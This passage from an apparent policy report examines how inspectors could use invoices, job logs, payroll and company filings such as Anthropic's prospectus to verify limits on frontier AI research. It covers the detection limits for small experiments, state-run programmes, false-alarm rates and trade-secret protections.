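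Denain and Wu then compared the cost of the final training runs, which produced the released models, with each company's total spending on research computing. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
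| Research computing without a released model | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

Each period's spending was compared with the models released about three months later, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. The rest of the money went on experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

The shares are less precise than they look. Denain and Wu give a range for only one of them, a version of the MiniMax figure that leaves out its Hailuo video models. That version has a median of 12.2% and a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. They consider it a lower bound because they removed Hailuo from the cost of the final runs but could not remove it from total research spending. Their estimate for Hailuo 02 alone ranges from $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of all MiniMax's research computing.

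The OpenAI figure depends on rough inputs too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its most expensive model of the period, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per H100 per hour. Multiplying the low estimates gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.19 billion, although the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme. The $5 billion total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI spread part of its research computing cost over two years.

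Better data may come as more companies sell shares to the public. Denain and Wu hoped for disclosures from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic, and the last two have since published prospectuses. An inspector could ask any of these companies for a fuller breakdown than investors get.

For an inspector, the differences between the companies matter almost as much as the low shares. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders could copy what works and so spend less on experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. An auditor's analytical procedure needs a fairly stable relationship, and a ratio that varies from 10% to 23% for reasons nobody has established is not stable enough.

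If the fictional developer's final training runs took the same shares of its research hours, they would account for 25 million to 59 million of the 260 million hours. Using dollar shares for hours is reasonable because the companies mostly pay for accelerators by the hour. Using them for arithmetic operations would be less reasonable, since accelerators are idle more of the time during experiments than during a final training run.

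No released model would account for the remaining 201 million to 235 million hours, about three times the amount the balance can reliably detect. These shares date from 2024 and 2025, and the unexplained part could grow as AI agents use more internal inference for research. If the developer declared that 30 million hours had gone into a failed experiment, the inspector would have no product to examine, only the logs, the code and the staff's memories.

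## Small, relabelled and off-the-books research

The records described so far would reveal some violations of a research restriction much better than others. The table compares four kinds that a developer or a government could commit.

| Violation | Records most likely to show it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A large undeclared data centre | Vendors' serial numbers, customs entries, utility bills, leases, loan documents | Accelerators sold before anyone kept track |
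| Forbidden work on declared accelerators | Job logs, project accounts, timesheets | Permitted work costs the same |
| Experiments too small to notice | Perhaps one server's invoice or a short cloud rental | The cost is far below any measurement error |
| A programme run by a state that controls the banks, utilities and tax office | Foreign vendors' sales records, trading partners' customs data | Domestic records may all be false |

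### A large undeclared data centre

A large secret site is the easiest of the four violations to find in financial records. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, seven times the threshold used by the fictional developer's financial auditor. The building and other equipment would add to that cost.

Physical searches work at about the same scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one in the sample.

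Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 or more if nobody was hiding them, but could not rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Sales records are better at showing who owns AI chips than where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but its search for large data centres has located only about 15% of the total. They expect that investigators could find the owners of all but roughly a million of the other 4.5 million. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

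Scher and Thiergart also advise tracking accelerators rather than buildings. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to uses other than AI, so an inspector working from a list of large power users would mostly visit irrelevant buildings.

Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that sales records have a 50% chance of revealing a particular site, satellite images 30% and an informant 20%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

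*1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 72%*

### The same money can pay for permitted or forbidden work

The most serious objection to financial checks is that they seldom show what the work was for. Suppose an agreement permits research on medical models and forbids research on better training methods. The fictional developer then moves 10 million of its 260 million research hours from the first to the second, using the same accelerators, buildings and staff. No invoice, electricity bill or payslip changes, and the residual stays the same.

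Vague rules would make this worse. A researcher who tests a new training method on medical scans may be doing permitted work, forbidden work or both, depending on the wording of the agreement. An inspector could know exactly how the project spent its money and still not know whether it broke the rules.

An agreement can avoid part of the problem by limiting the quantity of compute. If a developer could use at most 200 million accelerator-hours a year for research of any kind, an inspector who found 260 million could identify a breach without knowing what the hours were for. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes two such caps. One limits the operations a developer may carry out in a given period, such as 10²¹ a month. The other limits the hardware it may own and use, which purchase records could help to check directly.

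But a cap also restricts harmless research, and it limits the size of a violation without preventing one, because the developer can use its whole allowance for forbidden work.

Inspectors can learn more about purpose from project-level records, because different projects need different things. A medical-imaging project would normally pay for scans, for doctors to label them and perhaps for regulatory advice. If a project with that name used 10 million accelerator-hours and bought none of these, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. Scher suggests that developers register their research plans in advance, and an inspector could compare each plan with the project's staff, hours and purchases. But the developer writes most of these records, so plausible project accounts are only weak evidence that it has described its research honestly.

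Finding out what an accelerator was doing requires examining the work itself. Scher proposes that AI systems read developers' code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors see few trade secrets. The inspectors would need proof that all the relevant code was reviewed and that nobody could trick the reviewing system. They could also monitor workloads through signs such as power draw and memory traffic. Such monitoring might be enough to enforce a simple rule, such as a ban on all new training, but Scher expects most realistic rules to be harder to enforce.

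Accounts could show how much work the reviewers had not seen. If the jobs they reviewed used 250 million of the 260 million accelerator-hours spent on research, the other 10 million, equal to about 1,140 accelerators running all year, would have gone to running code that nobody had checked. Inspectors could then ask for that code, provided that the gap was larger than their measurement errors.

### What insiders can add

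People who worked on a project usually know what it was for, so they can supply information missing from the accounts. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering likely to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The model for whistleblowing is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customer funds a day. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

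If an AI agreement collects no fines, its members would have to fund the rewards themselves. Rewards also do not help employees who cannot safely contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees don't have to make contact first. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

Informants can be mistaken or have a grudge, so inspectors would need to check what they say against bills and job logs. Small projects also have few potential witnesses, and a project in which AI systems did most of the research would have even fewer.

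### Experiments too small to notice

Barnett tried to measure how much computing researchers need to develop a new idea. The study covers 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models on which these were based. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and worked out the speed of the hardware.

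Researchers developed about half of the 36 innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s. One was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors used one machine with eight older Nvidia chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 at full speed could do in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Researchers could confirm these with brief tests, though some of the tests needed many accelerators at once.

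At $2.74 per accelerator-hour, renting eight H100s for a year would cost about $192,000 and use 0.008% of the fictional developer's hours. Eight accelerators are less than a thousandth of the 8,600 that the balance of computing time could reliably detect. Scher calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable", even with every other known method.

Barnett's figures understate the computing researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and the figures leave out later tests at larger scale. Researchers may have needed less computing than they used, since they had little reason to limit their use. The study covers only the pretraining of open models.

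For innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity they used roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, the count at which the draft treaty bans training runs. Experiments of that size would be easier to find, but Barnett still concludes that caps on computing alone would not dramatically slow progress and would need support from measures such as laws.

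### Whether small experiments are enough

Small experiments can overstate or understate how useful a method will be in a large model. Earlier researchers had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach the same performance in pretraining by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more computing it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold, and adding published estimates for others brought the total to less than 100-fold.

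They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated the gap to 77 times at the scale of 2017 models, and to about 350 times for an early kind of Transformer at the scale of 2023 models.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing would slow the discovery of such methods as well as their use. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), so the figures for 2017 and 2023 depend on extending a trend a long way. More careful tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that even the earlier estimates of total progress could change by nearly a factor of ten under different statistical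 assumptions.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold, while the Transformer gave 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Companies seem to act on the same belief. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, AI laboratories spend so much on experiments partly because they need to test whether methods work at larger scale.

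A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Josephson's article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, objected that an idea does not have to work equally well at every size, as long as small experiments are enough to find it. The commenter pointed out that researchers first found the Transformer and two other major advances with about an hour of computing on one H100.

A more recent study gives this objection some support. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip, can show how a design will behave at larger sizes. This requires trying hundreds of settings at each size, far more than most researchers do. The pattern was accurate with 256 settings but not visible with 16.

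They used the method to work out where to put a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range. The field had originally taken almost three years to answer this question. The experiments used about as much computing as a handful of runs with billion-parameter models. However, the researchers already knew the accepted answer, which made the test easier than new research, and their predictions became unreliable at much larger sizes.

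Lourie and colleagues say the method does not yet work for research on training data. This may be a large gap, because Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found signs that better data contributed more to pretraining progress than better model designs did between 2019 and 2024. Their tests were small, and they call the strongest version of that conclusion naive. But if data matters that much, some of the most valuable research may need larger experiments.

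According to these studies, inspectors have no realistic chance of finding the first test of an idea, but the studies disagree about how much computing the next tests need. Josephson thinks dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough to identify promising methods. If a company that had declared nothing bought several hundred, the vendor's records could reveal the purchase. The same work inside a declared fleet of 100,000 would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

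Inspectors have a better chance of detecting secret research when someone uses its results to train a large model. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would stop a secret project from using those clusters to scale up its results. The reviews would not help if the project had its own large cluster.

According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, if most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a cap on the size of training runs would slow progress more than people had assumed, and there would be less need to ban research. Inspectors could then concentrate on quantity, which financial records measure best. Forethought is much less sure that the pattern holds for reinforcement learning.

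### A programme run by a state

A vendor's invoice, a bank statement and an electricity bill that agree are weak evidence if one government controls all three. Inspectors would have to look for records that government doesn't control. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Those companies' sales records, together with the customs data of trading partners, could show how many accelerators a country might have.

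This estimate would be weaker for a country with its own chip factories, because inspectors would need access to those factories to count their output. It would also miss accelerators that smugglers had already delivered without a reliable record.

Some evidence does not depend on financial records. Scher and colleagues note that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of accelerators uses about as much power as a small city, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to such industrial sites. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START barred the parties from interfering with each other's satellites and other monitoring equipment, and an AI agreement could include the same ban.

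For smaller sites, inspectors would need an informant or permission to visit. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no government has ever used this right. Under an AI agreement, governments might be just as reluctant to act on a suspicious import record.

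### Innocent differences and false alarms

Most differences between records will have ordinary causes. The figures in this table are invented.

| Cause | Example | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A provider bills December's computing in January | Daily usage log |
| Returns | A vendor's sales total still includes 450 faulty accelerators that the developer sent back | Serial numbers in the vendor's returns log |
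| Price changes | The hourly price falls from $2.74 to $2.50 in July, and an inspector who uses the old price all year finds 2,600 accelerators too few | Amended contract |
| Misclassification | The finance team records employees' use of a model as customer service | Request log for each account |

Even after inspectors have removed the obvious errors, most alarms may be false if few developers cheat. Suppose that 2% of developers cheat, and that a check flags 60% of the cheats and 5% of the honest developers. Of 1,000 developers, 20 would be cheating and 980 would be honest. The check would flag 12 cheats and 49 honest developers, so the chance that a flagged developer was cheating would be:

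*12 ÷ (12 + 49) ≈ 20%*

An inspector who treated a flag as proof would accuse about four honest developers for every cheat.

A second, independent check with the same error rates would help greatly. It would again flag about 7 of the 12 cheats, but only 2 or 3 of the 49 honest developers. About 75% of the developers flagged by both checks would be cheating. An inspector might get this independence by comparing a vendor's sales records with a utility's meter readings.

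A second check that used the same source would add little. If both checks relied on the same cloud bill, for example, a mistake in the bill could trigger both. The second check might then flag 90% of the cheats and 80% of the honest developers that the first had flagged. That would leave about 11 cheats and 39 honest developers, and raise the chance that a flagged developer was cheating only from 20% to 22%.

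The results also depend on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. If 10% of developers cheated, a developer with one flag would have a 57% chance of being guilty, and one with two independent flags a 94% chance. If only 0.5% cheated, the chances would be 6% and 42%. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but that is an estimate of total effort, not the number of offenders.

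A clean result is not very reassuring either. Of the 20 cheats in the original example, 8 would pass the first check. A developer that passed would have about a 0.9% chance of being a cheat, down from 2%.

An agreement might cover far fewer than 1,000 developers. If it covered only 20, each round of checks would still produce about one false alarm, as with the balance of computing time, and the chance that at least one developer was cheating would be about one in three.

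## Who may inspect the records, and how trade secrets are protected

Outside bodies in the United States can already inspect a developer's financial records, as an AI inspector would. The table lists the main ones.

| Who | Which records | Source of the power | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | Ledgers, contracts, bank balances | Contract with the company | Material misstatements |
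| Tax office (IRS) | Anything relevant to a tax bill, including banks' and suppliers' records | Summonses, which courts enforce | Unpaid tax |
| Securities regulator (SEC) | Published accounts, and other records during an investigation | Filing rules and subpoenas | Misleading statements to investors |
| Export-control agency (BIS) | Sales and shipping records, which exporters must keep for five years | Export-control law | Illegal exports |
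| Bank supervisors | Banks' records, including customers' loans and payments | Banking law | Unsafe lending, money laundering |
| Defence auditor (DCAA) | Costs and timesheets charged to government contracts | Contract terms and subpoenas | Overcharging |

None of these bodies checks what AI research a company does, because no law gives them that job. The law also limits their powers to their own purposes. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the IRS may demand records only if it has a legitimate purpose and the records are relevant to it. A tax examiner's summons for a cloud provider's bills would probably fail that test if its purpose were to enforce an AI agreement.

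The IRS comes closest to looking at research itself, since its engineers sometimes assess whether work claimed for the research credit was experimental, but they have no reason to ask whether it was dangerous. Defence auditors may see even less. In June 2025, for example, the Defense Department signed a fixed-amount agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Because the government was not reimbursing OpenAI's costs, its auditors had little reason to ask who had worked on what.

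### Why agencies cannot simply pool their records

US law makes tax information confidential, and an official who discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to five years. Investigators who want a company's tax return for a criminal case unrelated to tax usually need a court order. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn at work, unless another law allows it. Congress could add an AI inspector to the exceptions, but would have to do so for several agencies.

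Sharing records across borders is harder. Tax offices exchange a lot of information under treaties, but normally only for tax purposes. The OECD's model treaty also lets a country withhold information that would disclose a trade secret. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

Governments with enough leverage can overcome such barriers. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, tried for more than a decade to inspect the Chinese firms that audit companies listed in New York. It got full access only in 2022, after Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from US exchanges. The drafters of an AI agreement would do better to write access to records into the treaty than to rely on existing channels.

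### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anyone can read published accounts. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. Regulators do not vouch for such documents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that none has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". An amendment on 2 November added accounts to the end of September, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes were unaudited.

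Anthropic's accounts list computing and infrastructure as a single expense, which rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The prospectus also estimates how that expense was divided. Less than a third went on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) puts the amount at $2.4 billion. That leaves about $6.5 billion, mostly for research.

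This is too coarse for an inspector. If Anthropic paid between $2 and $3 per accelerator-hour, $6.5 billion would have rented between 500,000 and 750,000 H100s for the half year. The difference between those two estimates is more than twice the fictional developer's whole fleet. The press coverage also doesn't break research computing down into training, experiments and internal inference, the split an inspector of automated research would most want to know.

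Staff costs are even harder to isolate. Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the same six months, but that is more than its entire computing bill. The figure may be the total research budget, including pay, in which case the capital share was about two-thirds. A change in US accounting rules will remove some of this guesswork by requiring listed companies to disclose how much of each main expense line was employee pay, for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026.

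The prospectus is more specific about future purchases. The table combines terms from its first version, as reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), with the higher Google figure that Rijo found in the amendment.

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier, or for capacity never delivered |
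| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

After a further amendment, all purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Like other spending commitments, these sums are weak evidence of use. Some debts may also leave no bank record. Zinner notes that Amazon can recover part of its $6.2 billion in loans to Anthropic by deducting it from money it owes Anthropic.

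Outsiders have already used company filings for one small reconciliation. In *Anthropic, Amended*, an investment newsletter, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noticed that Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, while SpaceX reported $5.028 billion of revenue from an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg had reported that Customer B was Anthropic, though that isn't in either filing.

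The match is encouraging but approximate. Anthropic's figure is rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion, and $100 million would rent about 16,500 H100s for the quarter at $2.74 an hour. The short-term total may also include other suppliers. An outsider could not repeat the comparison for the largest suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that Google's and Amazon's filings showed their Anthropic deals only within much larger totals.

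The amendment's most direct evidence about automated research is in its text rather than its figures. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies have a strong reason to disclose such things in a prospectus because investors can sue over important omissions.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

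In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

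Neither company is known to have opened its invoices, payroll or bank records to these evaluators, whose work concerns models and safety. Employee-level access would not normally include payroll either. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that supervisors place inside large banks. Those examiners read a bank's accounts, so adding a forensic accountant to the team would fit the comparison.

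The companies grant this access voluntarily and could presumably end it. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will host evaluators unilaterally, but that it wants the whole industry to take any other steps towards the pacing that employees called for in July.

### Checking without exposing secrets

A rival could learn from purchasing records how much computing a developer has, what it pays and which chips it prefers. Some rivals already know part of this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its computing needs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To avoid spreading such information further, an inspector could send an accountant to compare the records with the declared research and report only any difference left unexplained.

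Accountants already offer a suitable service, called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The client and the accountant settle in advance exactly which steps the accountant will perform, and the accountant reports what each step found without giving an overall opinion. For the fictional developer's owned accelerators, the steps might be:

1. Get lists of serial numbers directly from the vendors.
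2. Compare them with the declaration, in both directions.
3. Check the returned units with the vendors, and visit the storeroom to count the spares.
4. Report how many accelerators remain unexplained.

The inspector would learn that 500 accelerators were unexplained, but not the prices, the vendors or the locations of the data centres. But if the report also gave the 500 as 1.25% of the owned fleet, anyone reading it could work out that the developer owned 40,000.

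A developer that knows the steps of the agreed procedures can prepare for them. The inspector should therefore keep the choice of samples secret until the day of the inspection, and should choose the accountant even if the developer pays.

Some questions will require an inspector to read the documents. The inspector could read them at the developer's office without taking copies, but would then struggle to compare them with a cloud provider's records elsewhere or notice later changes. Scher mentions a digitally signed ledger of a company's software code, which auditors could examine later. A developer could do the same with invoices and job logs by giving the inspector a digital fingerprint of each month's files. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them.

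In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a cryptographic prototype that can prove an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's parameters, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Anthropic has no plans to deploy it, but inspectors might eventually use something similar to check entries in a log of internal inference.

Aggregating published figures and delaying their release gives trade secrets some protection. US antitrust agencies used to tell health-care providers that they could safely exchange price and wage data if a third party collected them, they were more than three months old, and each statistic covered at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. Leading AI developers would have trouble meeting these conditions because there are so few of them and one would probably exceed 25%.

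Delaying publication protects trade secrets better in a fast-growing industry. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI study, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. With spending growing fourfold each year, a figure published six months late would be about half the current one. Inspectors would still need the figures promptly.

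### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting a site that holds unrelated secrets. They apply to short-notice challenge inspections, and diplomats call them managed access. The host government may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays and equipment
- log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether the treaty's listed chemicals are present
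- ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. To discourage abuse, the treaty's Executive Council can cancel a request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority.

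Several of these rules would suit financial records. A developer could black out prices and customers' names, and let inspectors choose invoices at random. A program that reports only whether two lists of serial numbers match could take the place of the restricted chemical test. Other rules would do harm. Computer logs are often the main evidence of how a developer used its accelerators, so logging off the computers would hide that evidence from inspectors, and 108 hours is plenty of time to delete files. The rules have also been tested only in exercises.

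### What inspection could cost

The accounting itself would be cheap for a large developer. If the fictional developer needed 20 accountants at $500,000 a year each, they would cost $10 million, or 0.2% of its known spending. The same team would take a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spent $50 million, so an agreement should scale the checks to the number of accelerators a company uses.

An inspectorate that collected every developer's cloud bills would be an obvious target for spies, and a leak could do a lot of damage. That is a good reason for it to keep unexplained discrepancies and digital fingerprints of the documents instead of the documents themselves.

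Staff would lose some privacy under almost any inspection scheme. Payroll records contain salaries, home addresses and sometimes immigration status, and a government could use them for purposes unrelated to AI. Confidentiality laws reduce this risk but don't remove it. In 2025 the IRS gave immigration officers the addresses of about 47,000 people, and that November a federal judge ruled that the agency had probably broken tax secrecy law. An inspector who needed only to match names to projects could ask the payroll company to leave out everything else.

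Scher goes further and considers monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and secure offices where they could not bring their own phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Financial checks are less intrusive than reading researchers' messages, but a government could still use a vague suspicion about an invoice to harass a company it disliked.

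### Lighter transparency or stronger powers

IFP prefers to start with voluntary publication. It wants companies to disclose how their research staff and use of AI in research are changing, how they divide computing between training, other research and customers, and how often people review the AI's work. It does not want the law to require this. Legal duties would instead cover risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

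IFP considers the commercial risk manageable because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the industry-wide technical facts. It also wants to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Existing US laws require less than IFP asks for. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models used internally, but neither has requirements specific to automated research. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would also require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use.

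Figures that companies publish voluntarily would cost little and help outsiders follow trends. They would do little to expose a company that wanted to deceive, because it could publish false figures or none, and nobody outside would have the records to contradict it.

Scher's options for stronger powers include placing full-time auditors inside the organisations most likely to do restricted research, modelled on the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Another option is to have five or more employees in different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. US law already makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks the employee statements would be cheap but would not stop a highly competent violator.

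A narrower power might be more useful than either. Auditors' confirmation letters work only if the recipients cooperate, and cloud contracts often forbid providers from discussing their customers. A law could require vendors, cloud providers and utilities to tell an inspector how many accelerators, hours or kilowatt-hours they supplied to a named developer, without disclosing prices. The inspector would not examine the developer's own files unless the answers failed to match its declaration.

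The inspector might then need to search. Scher suggests international warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country had agreed to. American courts might expect what the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. No court has decided whether an unexplained residual of 500 accelerators would be probable cause.
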